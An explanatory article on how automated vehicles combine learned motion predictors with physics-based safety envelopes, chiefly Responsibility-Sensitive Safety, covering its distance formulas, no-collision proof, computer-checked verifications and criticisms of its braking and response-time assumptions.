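# Combining learned motion predictors with kinematic safety envelopes in automated vehicles

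## Motion predictors, planners and safety envelopes

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose software does the steering, accelerating and braking. The software has to allow for what nearby vehicles might do next, such as brake or change lanes. Engineers train a model, called a motion predictor, on recorded traffic to forecast where the surrounding vehicles will go. They also set limits on distance, speed and braking, called a safety envelope, that follow from the physics of motion and apply whatever the forecast. When a forecast is wrong, what happens depends largely on how the designers have combined the predictor with the envelope.

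The ego vehicle is the automated vehicle whose decisions are under discussion. An adjacent vehicle is in the next lane, alongside the ego vehicle or slightly ahead of or behind it. A cut-in happens when another vehicle moves into the ego vehicle's lane, either close in front of the ego vehicle or into its side.

### From sensors to steering

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) divides the work of an automated vehicle into sensing, planning and acting. Prediction sits between sensing and planning. Perception software turns camera images, radar echoes and lidar (laser-ranging) returns into a list of objects, each with a position, speed and heading. The motion predictor extends each object's track a few seconds into the future. The planner then looks for a path and speed that let the automated vehicle make progress while staying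 clear of the forecast tracks. A controller converts that plan into steering, throttle and brake commands, and the cycle starts again a fraction of a second later.

Traditional systems keep these stages as separate modules. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned driving systems, describes the connections between such modules as brittle: a predictor may, for instance, produce forecasts that the planner cannot use. End-to-end systems train the stages together, with the final driving plan as the goal. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a related arrangement in a working robotaxi service. An encoder fuses camera, lidar and radar data, and a single decoder then predicts the behaviour of other road users and generates trajectories (timed paths) for the ego vehicle. Waymo still keeps an explicit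 record of objects and road layout. This record is important for safety because distance rules need positions and speeds, and there would be far less to check in a network that went straight from pixels to a steering angle.

### What a predictor takes in and puts out

*Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that won Waymo's 2025 challenge for forecasting interacting road users. It takes in a map, divided into polygons that carry lane shapes and traffic rules, and the recent track of each nearby road user: position, velocity, heading, size and type. For each vehicle, it outputs six possible paths, each with a confidence score. It predicts several paths because the same past can lead to different futures. For example, a car nearing a junction may turn or go straight on.

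A recorded scene contains only the future that took place, so training never confirms the alternatives. Zhou and colleagues note that many models produce near-duplicate paths with scores that barely differ. The scores in their own model need not add up to one, because they are used to rank the paths. A planner may therefore be wrong to treat a score of 0.05 as a 5% chance of that path.

Other models predict a manoeuvre, which is a category (keep lane, change left or change right), usually with a probability. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of road-scene datasets, treats predicting an intention as classification (choosing a label) and predicting a path as regression (estimating numbers). The usual inputs for predicting lane changes are simple. One model described in *A Survey on Data-Driven Modeling of Human Drivers' Lane-Changing Decisions* (Huang, Xie and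 colleagues, 2025) uses the speed differences between a vehicle and its neighbours, the gap to the vehicle ahead, and the gaps to the vehicles in front and behind in the adjacent lanes. A label is easy to use in a rule, but it leaves out when the vehicle will move and how sharply.

### High average accuracy and the single case

One version of the predictor by Zhou and colleagues had an average error of 0.52 metres on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of more than 500,000 recorded traffic segments. This figure counts only the most accurate of the six predicted paths, chosen after the event, and a planner cannot know in advance which path that will be. In 12% of cases, none of the six was close enough to the real path to count as a hit. On the harder task of jointly forecasting several interacting road users, the winning entry of 2025 missed in 38% of cases.

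Easy cases dominate these averages. In nuScenes, another widely used dataset, most vehicles hold a nearly constant velocity over the short span of a forecast, according to *Vehicle Trajectory Prediction via Neural Fusion of Multiple EKF-Based Trajectory Candidates* (2026), so a model can do well by extending a straight line. *SAIL* (2026), a study of prediction in rare situations, reports that one predictor from 2021 had an average error at the end of the forecast of 2.52 metres over all cases and 21.92 metres over the worst 1%. The worst cases are selected by their error, so a high figure is expected, and newer models do better on them. Even so, leaving them out would lower the overall average by only about 20 centimetres, to 2.32 metres.

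The size of a displacement error is also a poor measure of danger. At motorway speed, an error of half a metre along the lane rarely matters, but the same error sideways can change whether a car is predicted to be in the ego vehicle's lane. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) examined planner outputs in rare scenes and found that displacement scores did not reliably match the safety failures that human raters identified.

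More test driving does not settle the matter either. Suppose a system causes an accident with probability p in any hour of driving and is tested for 1/p hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that the chance of seeing no accident, (1 − p)^(1/p), is at least e⁻², or about 14%. For small p it is close to 37%, so an accident-free test of that length is weak evidence that the accident rate is below p. For the target they propose, one fatality in a billion hours, the test would take about thirty billion miles and would have to start again after any change to the planning software. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports one of the longest driverless records, which is less than a hundredth of that distance.

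### The boxed-in car

Even if forecasts cannot be trusted in individual cases, a vehicle cannot practically ignore them and assume that every neighbour will do the most harmful thing physics allows. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue this using the example of a car in the middle lane of a motorway, with other vehicles ahead, behind and on both sides. If the vehicle on the left swerves into it, the car cannot ensure its own safety, because braking, accelerating and moving right all lead towards another vehicle. This situation will arise sooner or later on any motorway with more than two lanes, so a vehicle that had to avoid it could not use such roads.

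Even in single file, assuming that the car in front could stop dead would require the ego vehicle to keep its whole stopping distance clear at all times. At 108 km/h (30 m/s), with one second to react and braking at 6 m/s², that distance is 30 + 30²/(2 × 6) = 105 metres. On a busy motorway, other drivers would move into a gap of that size, and the ego vehicle would have to drop back again.

Human drivers compromise by leaving enough room for the car ahead to brake hard, but not enough for it to stop as if it had hit a wall. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model introduced in Mobileye's 2017 paper, turns such reasonable expectations into numbers, such as the hardest braking by the car in front that the ego vehicle must allow for. Assuming harder braking covers more of what real drivers do but makes the ego vehicle drive more cautiously. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators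 should set these values.

### What a safety envelope is

A safety envelope is a set of limits on distance, speed and acceleration, computed from equations of motion and stated assumptions about other vehicles. It guarantees that the ego vehicle will avoid the kinds of collision the equations cover, as long as the other vehicles stay within the assumptions and the ego vehicle's sensors and brakes work. This guarantee does not depend on the accuracy of a forecast.

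Automatic emergency braking also uses distances and speeds, but it acts only when a crash is imminent. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) describes systems that brake once the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, falls to between one and two seconds. If a car travels at 10 m/s (36 km/h) behind another at 9.99 m/s, the closing speed is 0.01 m/s, so a system with a two-second threshold doesn't brake until the gap is 2 centimetres. A safety envelope is instead based on whether the rear car could still stop in time if the front car braked now. Late braking also has to be hard, up to 1.5 g in some systems, and the car behind may not stop in time. Manufacturers therefore tune these systems to avoid false triggers and accept more missed ones. The example is extreme, and Mobileye was promoting its own preventive system in the paper. The paper also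 cites an insurance-industry study that found 64% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes among cars with collision warning and emergency braking.

Penalising collisions during training is a different approach. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can on average, and its designers can deduct a large sum for every crash. In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) calculated how large that penalty must be. If an ordinary trip earns between −1 and 1, and a crash has probability p and penalty r, crashes lower the average reward by pr. When pr is negligible, a reckless policy that completes more overtaking manoeuvres can earn a higher average reward than a careful one, so r must be far greater than 1/p. For a crash probability of one in a billion, the penalty must be far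 above a billion. The variance of the reward grows roughly as pr², which is then larger than r, and the noise obscures the learning signal. The program would also need about a billion trips to encounter one crash. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues concluded that hard constraints belong outside the learned part.

Ten years later Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, likewise argue that penalties reduce collisions without ruling them out, and that learned behaviour gets worse on unfamiliar road layouts. They use one safety function both as a reward in training and as a filter that corrects unsafe commands while the vehicles drive. The safety guarantee comes from the filter, which in simulation prevented every collision that the policies would have had without it. The guarantee assumes that all the vehicles cooperate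 and broadcast their positions and routes without delay, an assumption that human drivers do not meet.

Guan and colleagues surveyed work across end-to-end driving up to June 2026 and found that few published systems come with formal guarantees. Most offer empirical improvements, such as better benchmark scores, collision-aware training or an emergency-braking module. The finding covers only the open literature, because companies disclose too little about their own systems for Guan and colleagues to judge them. They expect practical vehicles to need a separate assurance layer that checks whether each trajectory the learned planner proposes stays inside a verified or rule-based envelope.

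### Three roles for a prediction

That division of labour is one of three ways to combine a prediction with an envelope.

| Role of the prediction | What the prediction decides | What the envelope decides | When the prediction is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping the proposal | Which path the planner puts forward | Whether the vehicle may follow that path | The check rejects or corrects the path, at some cost in comfort or progress |
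| Adding caution | How much extra distance or early slowing to add | The minimum, which the prediction cannot lower | After a missed cut-in the ordinary minimum still applies; a false alarm causes needless slowing |
| Replacing an assumption | Which movements of a neighbour count as possible | Limits for those movements only | The limits may allow a collision |

In Waymo's deployed robotaxis, predictions shape the proposed trajectory, and Waymo says an independent onboard layer checks every proposal against physics-based constraints and traffic laws. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's head of onboard software, says better models alone are not enough because even the best "still hallucinate". However, Waymo also calls the checking layer AI-based, and a learned check does not by itself provide the conditional proof that equations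 can. Choosing how strict to make the check is difficult in any such design. Guan and colleagues warn that an over-cautious monitor makes the vehicle freeze or crawl, while a permissive one filters out very little.

Adding caution never shrinks the minimum distances, but each false alarm slows the ego vehicle for nothing, with other traffic close behind it.

Replacing an assumption is the risky role for a predictor, because a wrong prediction then removes the margin that should have covered the error. This role appeals to engineers because planning for fewer possible movements allows smaller gaps and smoother driving. Some try to quantify the risk with conformal prediction. They run the predictor on held-back cases, measure its errors, and draw a region around each new forecast, large enough to contain the real outcome with a chosen probability, say 99%. The planner then keeps out of that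 region. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) notes that such guarantees remain probabilistic and that the region need not come close to the full set of positions the other vehicle could reach. The 99% also depends on new traffic resembling the held-back cases. It is an average over all cases, so if one vehicle in a hundred cuts in, the region can miss every cut-in and the method can still achieve 99%.

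A safety constraint can depend on a prediction without this being obvious. In the 2016 design by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, the hard constraints forbid the ego vehicle from coming close to another vehicle's predicted path at about the same moment, so they are only as reliable as the prediction. RSS, which the same three authors published a year later, calculates the safe distance from stated limits on what the other vehicle may do, without using a prediction.

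## The distances, rules and proof of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Without a prediction, a designer needs some other limit on what neighbouring vehicles might do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues took theirs from tort law, the law of compensation for harm. Drivers owe one another a duty of care, so they must take reasonable care when doing something that could hurt someone else. A computer needs this standard as numbers in advance, but the law does not express it in metres or seconds, and courts work out what it meant in a particular crash only afterwards.

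RSS is an attempt to supply those numbers. Its rules should match how people judge driving, while leaving the vehicle assertive enough to get through traffic. Engineers should also be able to prove that a vehicle obeys them. This is hard because an action that looks harmless now could lead to a crash much later, in which case checking only the present moment would not be enough. The rules must therefore ensure that a vehicle that obeys them now can still obey them a moment later.

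### Five rules and an argument about testing

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues started from five common-sense rules:

1. Do not hit the car in front. RSS turns this into a minimum following distance.
2. Do not cut in recklessly. A vehicle changing lanes must leave a safe distance to the vehicle it moves in front of.
3. Right of way is given, not taken. A driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is room to stop.
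4. Take care where visibility is poor. A driver may assume that hidden road users move at reasonable speeds, and must drive slowly enough to cope with them.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another one, even if someone else created the danger.

They argued for formal rules partly because they distrusted testing. They calculated that tens of billions of test miles would be necessary (see the previous section), and they also objected to the usual substitutes. A company can collect easy miles on empty roads. Counting disengagements, when a human safety driver takes over, has the same weakness, and near-misses may be a poor guide to the rarest crashes. Passing a fixed list of test scenarios may show only that the software suits that list.

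*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* argues that a simulator validated on one version of the driving software can miss dangers in the next. Suppose a simulator reproduces the accident rate of one version almost perfectly. With a probability of one in a hundred million, a new version does something odd that confuses human drivers and leads to a crash. The simulator can miss this problem because it didn't need to model how people react to that behaviour to be accurate about the old version.

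Measurement is still needed despite these arguments, because the numbers that go into RSS are assumptions about how hard real cars brake and how fast real software reacts. The model also covers only nominal safety, which is whether the vehicle makes safe decisions when its hardware and software work as intended.

### The distance to the car in front

For following distance, RSS considers a bad but plausible sequence of events. The front car brakes hard. The rear car, which happens to be speeding up, keeps accelerating until its response time runs out, and then brakes rather less hard until it stops. The distance is safe if the cars still do not touch. The calculation needs these quantities:

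- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the response time.
- a_max,accel is the hardest acceleration of the rear car during the response time.
- a_min,brake is the least braking that the rear car will apply after the response time.
- a_max,brake is the hardest braking by the front car that the rear car must allow for.

During the response time, the rear car covers v_r·ρ at its original speed, plus ½·a_max,accel·ρ² because it is accelerating. Its speed is then v_r + ρ·a_max,accel. A car that brakes steadily at a rate a from speed v needs v/a seconds to stop and averages half its initial speed, so it covers v²/(2a). This gives the rear car's braking distance, and also the distance that the front car covers before it stops. The gap must make up the difference:

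d_min = [ v_r·ρ + ½·a_max,accel·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_max,accel)² / (2·a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2·a_max,brake) ]₊

The small plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. The result is negative when the front car is so much faster that it would stop far beyond the rear car.

In this example, a rear car travels at 30 m/s (108 km/h) behind a front car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its response time of 0.5 seconds, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s².

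| Part of the distance | Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Travel at 30 m/s during the response time | 15.0 m | 15.0 m |
| Extra travel from accelerating | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
| Braking from 31 m/s to a stop | 120.1 m | 80.1 m |
| Less the front car's stopping distance | −39.1 m | −39.1 m |
| Safe distance | 96.3 m | 56.3 m |

Changing only the assumed braking of the rear car changes the required distance by 40 metres, which at 30 m/s is the difference between a gap of 1.9 seconds and one of 3.2 seconds. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s², doubling the response time to one second adds 21 metres, and allowing for a front car that brakes at 10 m/s² adds about 8 metres.

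The value of a_min,brake can be lower than the brakes' maximum. Designers often choose a comfortable rate, partly for the passengers and partly for whoever is following. A higher value shortens the gap in ordinary driving but requires harder braking when something goes wrong. *Vision Zero*, a later paper by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, generalises the definition to any braking profile, meaning any specified pattern of speed over time until the car stops. Braking at the constant rates above is one such profile.

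When two cars approach head-on, the safe distance is the sum of the distances each covers while reacting and braking, whereas for cars travelling in the same direction, the front car's stopping distance reduces it. The car travelling in the wrong direction must brake harder than the one in its proper lane.

### The distance to the side

RSS measures positions along and across the lane, so it treats a bend as straight road. A car that follows the edge of a widening lane has no lateral speed in these coordinates, although it is moving away from the lane's centre.

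Let v₁ and v₂ be the lateral speeds of the left and right cars, with movement to the right counting as positive. The assumed sequence resembles the one for following. Each car accelerates towards the other at a_lat,accel for the whole response time ρ, then slows its sideways movement at a_lat,brake until it has none left. At the end of the response time, the lateral speeds are u₁ = v₁ + ρ·a_lat,accel and u₂ = v₂ − ρ·a_lat,accel. The safe gap between the facing sides of the two cars is:

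d_lat = μ + [ ρ·(v₁ + u₁)/2 + u₁²/(2·a_lat,brake) − ( ρ·(v₂ + u₂)/2 − u₂²/(2·a_lat,brake) ) ]₊

The first term in the square bracket is the left car's average lateral speed multiplied by the response time, which is how far it moves to the right before it begins to correct. The second term is how far it moves while correcting. The inner bracket contains the same two parts for the right car. Movement to the left is negative, so if the right car drifts towards the left car, the inner bracket is negative, and subtracting it increases the required gap.

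μ is a small margin that must remain after both cars have stopped moving sideways, because drivers and steering systems always weave a little. For the same reason, RSS does not require a lateral speed of exactly zero. A car has a "μ-lateral-velocity" of zero if it returns to its present lateral position before it leaves a band of width μ centred on that position. Taken literally, this definition depends on the car's future path, so software in a moving car has to estimate the value, while an investigator with a recording can determine it exactly.

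Two cars driving straight side by side still need more than μ between them, because each must allow for the other accelerating sideways during the response time. A later section applies the formula to motorway values.

### Dangerous situations and the required response

Two cars can collide only if they are close both longitudinally and laterally, so RSS defines a situation as dangerous when both gaps are smaller than their safe distances. Cars side by side in neighbouring lanes are always too close longitudinally, but this is acceptable if the lateral gap is safe. A car following another in the same lane has no lateral gap, so it needs a safe longitudinal one.

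The danger threshold is the moment when the second of the two distances becomes unsafe. The proper response acts along that distance's axis, because the cars were safely separated along it until then.

| Situation | Distance that failed last | Basic proper response |
|---|---|---|
| The gap to a car in the same lane closes | Longitudinal | The rear car brakes |
| A car moves over at a safe distance ahead, then slows down | Longitudinal | The rear car brakes |
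| Two cars approach head-on in one lane | Longitudinal | Both cars brake |
| A car alongside drifts across | Lateral | The drifting car stops its sideways movement |
| A car cuts in too close ahead | Lateral | The car cutting in stops its sideways movement |

In the longitudinal case, the rear car may accelerate by up to a_max,accel during the response time. It must then brake at a_min,brake or harder until the distance is safe again. The only limit on the front car is that it must not brake harder than a_max,brake. In the lateral case, both cars may accelerate sideways, up to the limit, during the response time. Each must then bring its lateral speed down to zero, after which the cars may move apart but not closer together.

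These rules handle cut-ins awkwardly, because they do not always require the ego vehicle to brake. Suppose an adjacent vehicle slightly ahead of the ego vehicle cuts in at an unsafe distance. The lateral distance was the last to become unsafe, so the basic rules require only a lateral response. An ego vehicle driving straight already meets that requirement, so any duty to brake has to come from the fifth rule.

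### The no-collision proof

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that cars following these rules never collide. They show that the cars are safe at the start and that cars safe at one stage remain safe at the next.

The proof applies to any two cars and starts before either has set off, when the situation is not dangerous. If the situation never becomes dangerous, the cars cannot collide, because they would first have to be too close in both directions. Otherwise, there is a first dangerous moment, when one of the distances has just fallen to its minimum. That minimum is defined to be large enough for the proper response to work. Both cars respond, and they either regain a safe distance or stop closing in on each other without having touched. The argument then repeats from the next moment that is not dangerous.

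With more than two cars, the ego vehicle works out its response to each neighbour separately. Each response limits the ego vehicle's acceleration, and the vehicle obeys the strictest limit. This works only because the responses never conflict. If RSS also required a front car to speed up whenever another car approached fast from behind, the front car might have to accelerate for one neighbour and brake for another. Checking neighbours one at a time also reduces the computation needed.

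The proof assumes that every car complies with the rules at all times. In a single lane, the rear car relies on the car in front only to keep its braking within a_max,brake and not reverse. Between lanes, the ego vehicle relies on its neighbour to stop moving sideways. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) likewise notes that the proof constrains all traffic participants, not only the vehicle under study. If a collision still happens and nothing was hidden from view, at least one of the two cars broke the rules, and RSS holds that car responsible. The theorem therefore cannot rule out a crash when a human driver cuts in carelessly, though it can be used to determine who was at fault.

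### Proofs checked by computer

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, presents the model as a way to break safety down into checkable conditions from which collision avoidance follows as a theorem. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) explains why this is feasible for vehicles whose software nobody can fully analyse. The proof treats each vehicle as a black box under a contract, which consists of a distance condition and a response that keeps the vehicle safe if the condition holds when the response begins. A learned planner inside the box doesn't make the proof harder, but engineers still have to ensure that the vehicle meets the contract.

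A proof on paper can contain gaps, and two groups have used software to check every step of proofs about RSS. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. They proved that the longitudinal rules prevent collisions, both for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars meeting head-on. They also proved that the distances are minimal, meaning that if the initial gap is shorter than d_min by any amount, some sequence of permitted behaviour ends in a crash.

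This second result bears on the common complaint that RSS distances are too conservative. *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating critical test scenes, describes RSS as widely adopted but its distance formulas as intentionally conservative. The longitudinal formula adds no distance beyond what its assumptions require. The caution comes from the assumptions themselves, which are that the rear car accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes moderately, while the front car brakes at its assumed maximum.

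The central step in Strauss and Mitsch's proof is an invariant, a condition that stays true throughout the drive. At every moment, if both cars started braking with no delay, the rear car would not stop beyond the front car. In the worked example, where the rear car brakes at 6 m/s², this requires a gap of about 36 metres. The other 20 metres of the safe distance cover the response time. They left the lateral rules for future work because a car can reverse its sideways movement without first coming to a halt, and the longitudinal proof does not carry over easily.

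Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff, in *Modeling and Analysing Cyber-Physical Systems in HOL-CSP*, did include the lateral rules. Using the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, they found that the theorem was true but that the original argument for it had gaps. As they reconstruct it, the argument was that if the front car is ahead at the beginning and end of an interval, no collision took place in between. But the two position curves can cross and cross back within the interval. The argument also conflated the response time, a property of the vehicle, with the interval at which an observer samples the motion.

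The repair needed a stronger invariant than "no collision so far", so Crisafulli and colleagues used essentially the same zero-delay condition as Strauss and Mitsch. Their proof for two cars took 700 lines. Extending it to any number of cars in a lane added about 100, which supported the original claim that this extension was easy. The lateral version was difficult and required 64 separate cases. They also listed the theorem's assumptions: every car knows the exact position, speed and acceleration of all the others, never mistakes one kind of road user for another, and moves exactly according to its chosen acceleration.

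*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) describes another problem with what happens before the cars stop. The distance formula compares only their stopping positions. This is sufficient if the front car brakes harder than the rear car, because the gap is then smallest either at the outset or once both have stopped. It can fail if the rear car brakes harder. Suppose the rear car travels at 30 m/s for half a second and then brakes at 8 m/s², while the front car brakes at 4 m/s² from 20 m/s. The formula gives a safe distance of 21.3 metres. But the rear car gains 23.5 metres on the front car before their speeds are equal, so at that distance they collide before either has stopped.

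Koopman and colleagues add a second calculation for such cases and use whichever distance is larger. The original lemma excludes these cases by assuming that a_min,brake is smaller than a_max,brake, and Strauss and Mitsch make the same assumption. The correction therefore matters mainly to engineers who want to shorten the gap behind a vehicle with weak brakes.

Computer-checked proofs also have practical by-products. Strauss and Mitsch used their model to derive a monitor that compares a car's actual behaviour with what the proof permits. In one simulation, a faulty controller kept accelerating for one time step too long. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, when the proper response could still have prevented the collision.

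Crisafulli and colleagues proved that a shorter following distance is also safe. A car can measure its own acceleration, so the calculation need not assume that it is accelerating as hard as possible. For two cars at 110 km/h with a one-second response time, this cuts the distance from 90 to 69 metres if the rear car is holding its speed. With a response time of 0.03 seconds, which they consider typical of an automated system, the distance falls only from 40 to 39 metres. Measurements described at the end of this section suggest that 0.03 seconds is about ten times too short for a complete driving system, so the reduction may be larger than their table implies.

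### The evasive manoeuvre and its naive prediction

The fifth rule applies when a situation is already dangerous and the other car has not made its proper response. The ego vehicle must then carry out a legal evasive manoeuvre, if one exists. An evasive manoeuvre is a planned path, over a set period, that avoids a collision with the other car and ends with the two no longer in danger. To be legal, it must begin with accelerations that respect the proper response towards every other vehicle and stay within the general limits on braking, acceleration and sideways movement. The boxed-in car of the previous section may have no legal manoeuvre, in which case it has no further duty under this rule.

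Whether a path avoids the other car depends on where that car is going, so this rule needs a predictor. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a very simple one, called the naive prediction. It starts from the other car's current position, speed and acceleration along each axis and assumes that the acceleration will stay constant. If the car is slowing down along an axis, it is assumed to stop and stay stopped on that axis rather than move backwards.

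The naive prediction can underestimate or overestimate how far a vehicle will move sideways. Suppose an adjacent vehicle is drifting towards the ego vehicle at 1 m/s, and its driver is correcting the drift at 0.5 m/s². According to the naive prediction, the vehicle will stop drifting after two seconds, one metre closer. If the driver stops correcting straight away, it will be two metres closer by then and still approaching. At the start of a lane change, the prediction can be too large. If a vehicle is moving sideways at 0.2 m/s and accelerating at 0.5 m/s², the naive prediction puts it more than seven metres across after five seconds, which is about two lanes, although its driver probably wants to move only one.

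The ego vehicle may brake too gently and be hit if the naive prediction understates the other car's movement, and it brakes harder than it needs to if the prediction overstates it. Neither error loosens the basic rules, and the no-collision proof does not rely on the prediction. The prediction has the "adding caution" role in the previous section's table. In principle, designers could replace it with a learned predictor and the theorem would still hold, provided the manoeuvres stayed legal.

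The timing of the duty to evade is a more serious limitation. During the response time, a neighbour may accelerate sideways up to the limit without breaking any rule. On a literal reading, the ego vehicle therefore has no duty to evade until the neighbour's response time has passed and the neighbour has failed to correct. The rules allow the ego vehicle to brake sooner but do not specify when, and a prediction could inform that decision.

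### Mobileye's check against 37 crash scenarios

Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* applies the rules to a catalogue from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The catalogue sorts crashes in 2004 data into 37 types of situation, which cover about 99.4% of crashes involving cars and other light vehicles. For each type, the company worked out which party would be at fault under RSS and whether a person would agree.

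A vehicle that changes lanes is to blame for a collision with the vehicle behind if it did not leave a safe longitudinal distance. The vehicle behind must still make what Mobileye calls a minimal evasive effort, such as moderate braking, so that the danger does not last. When a car drifts out of its lane toward a car beside it, the longitudinal distance is already unsafe. The situation becomes dangerous when the lateral distance also becomes unsafe, and the drifting car is to blame if it does not stop its sideways movement.

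The 99.4% overstates the exercise's coverage, because Mobileye left out crashes that do not arise from the interaction of several road users, such as those caused by vehicle failure, loss of control or a stationary object. Mobileye also judged its own model, without asking a panel of drivers or lawyers. It accepts that RSS may assign blame differently from people in one kind of junction crash. If the car with priority had room to stop, RSS can blame that car alone, whereas many people would also blame the car that pulled out. The company argues that RSS never clears an automated vehicle of blame when people would hold it responsible, so the disagreement makes its vehicles more careful.

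The exercise only assigns blame, so it doesn't show how many of these crashes an RSS vehicle would have avoided. The document also states that worst-case assumptions remove the need to estimate "road user intentions". That is true of the distance formulas, but the evasive effort still depends on a guess about what the other driver will do next.

### Brakes, friction and slopes

The most persistent criticism of RSS is that nobody knows the exact values to put into it. Koopman and colleagues set out the difficulties in detail. Intel, which owned RSS's developer, Mobileye, funded their research and employed one of the coauthors, Weast.

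The ego vehicle cannot measure how well the car ahead can brake. That car may decelerate harder than a_max,brake if it has new tyres or upgraded brakes, or if it hits a fallen boulder. The ego vehicle's own braking can be weaker than expected because of worn or overheated brakes, cold tyres or a splash from a puddle. Friction can also vary over a few metres. In snow, the front car may brake on a cleared wheel track while the ego vehicle, slightly to one side, slides on ice. On a bend, the tyres use some of their grip for turning, which leaves less for braking.

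Gravity works against the brakes on a downhill slope. A 6% gradient reduces both cars' braking by about 0.6 m/s². In the worked example, where the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² on the level, this lengthens the safe distance from 56 to 62 metres.

No single following distance can serve for all conditions without making the vehicle useless in good weather or unsafe in bad. Koopman and colleagues calculated the following distance for two cars travelling at 25 m/s. If the front car could brake at up to 1 g (9.8 m/s²) and the ego vehicle at no less than 0.6 g, the distance was about 40 metres. It rose to 727 metres with the ego vehicle on ice and the front car on a good surface, and fell to 1.4 metres when the ego vehicle had excellent brakes and the front car very poor ones.

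They propose dividing driving conditions into many small regions, such as flat dry road or steep icy road. Each region has its own bounds on friction and braking, and the proof holds within those bounds. The vehicle may still select the wrong region, though it can use indirect evidence to choose, for instance by expecting ice on a bridge when the temperature is near freezing. This approach is sensible, but it makes the envelope depend on a judgement about the road. If the vehicle selects "dry" and the road is icy, its safe distance is too short. The previous section described this risk for any prediction that replaces an assumption.

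Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism. They acknowledged that the rear car cannot know the true value of a_max,brake, and that the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than that. They proposed that regulators set the values, which could differ for wet or icy roads and for automated and human drivers. Mobileye later gave the task to industry and standards bodies, with regulators probably convening them. The standard IEEE 2846, which a later section covers, is one result of such discussions.

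This answer works better for assigning responsibility than for preventing collisions. A regulator can decide what a driver is entitled to assume, and so who is to blame when the assumption fails, but that decision does not change how hard the car in front can brake. Koopman and colleagues also note that the longitudinal guarantee can break when a vehicle cuts in and is suddenly too close ahead, and no choice of braking values prevents that.

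### Swerving instead of braking

Drivers sometimes avoid a crash by steering, but the basic RSS response to a braking car ahead is only to brake. *Safe Swerve Maneuvers for Autonomous Driving*, by De Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki, extends RSS so that the rear car may also move into a free neighbouring lane or onto the shoulder. They show that a car with this option can safely follow more closely than one that can only brake. The advantage is greatest at high speed. The time a car needs to move over one lane hardly depends on its speed, so the distance it covers in a swerve grows in proportion to its speed, while its braking distance grows with the square of its speed.

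Standard RSS treats a car as a point that can accelerate sideways freely. A real car has to turn to move sideways, and it takes up more width while turning. De Iaco and colleagues use the kinematic bicycle model, which represents a car by one steered front wheel and one rear wheel, and enclose the turning body in a rectangle. They compared swerves from this model with those from a more detailed model that includes tyre grip. The simpler model gave a reliable upper bound on the distance as long as the lateral acceleration stayed within a limit.

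The extension assumes that a vehicle either brakes or swerves, never both at once, and that it does not return after committing to a new lane. Most importantly, it assumes that the neighbouring lane is free. If a vehicle follows closely because it can swerve, that lane must stay free for the next few seconds, but an adjacent vehicle may move into the space. The shorter distance therefore requires predicting what adjacent vehicles will do, which the braking rule avoids.

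### Longer response times when computing moves off the vehicle

Engineers control the response time more directly than any other input to RSS. Some designs save energy and hardware in the vehicle by sending part of the computation over a mobile network to a roadside server, but the added delay lengthens the response time. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) studies a vehicle that offloads its trajectory planning in this way.

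The response time was measured over 500 runs by making a dummy object appear in front of a simulated vehicle and timing the vehicle's reaction. In 99% of runs, the vehicle reacted within 0.319 seconds when it did its own planning and within 0.450 seconds when a server did the planning. In the worked example with braking at 6 m/s², the slower response lengthens the safe distance from about 49 to 54 metres.

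The vehicle checks both distances. If the situation is safe even with the longer response time, the server may continue to plan. If it is dangerous with the longer time but safe with the local response time plus the time needed to switch back, Dehler and colleagues call it "guarded". The server then keeps planning, and the vehicle starts its own planner at a low update rate so it is ready to take over. If the situation is dangerous by both checks, the vehicle switches to local planning and makes its proper response. This preparation cut the average switching time from 96 to 54 milliseconds. In simulation, the vehicle spent much less time in dangerous situations while offloading than with two earlier methods, though it also offloaded less.

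The RSS proof needs a response time that the vehicle never exceeds, but Dehler and colleagues use the 99% value. At ten planning cycles a second, they expect the vehicle to exceed it about once every ten seconds. They consider this acceptable because the next cycle, a tenth of a second later, will very probably be on time. This reasoning works if delays occur at random, but they also point out that dense traffic can slow the software down, so late cycles may come in clusters when distances are shortest.

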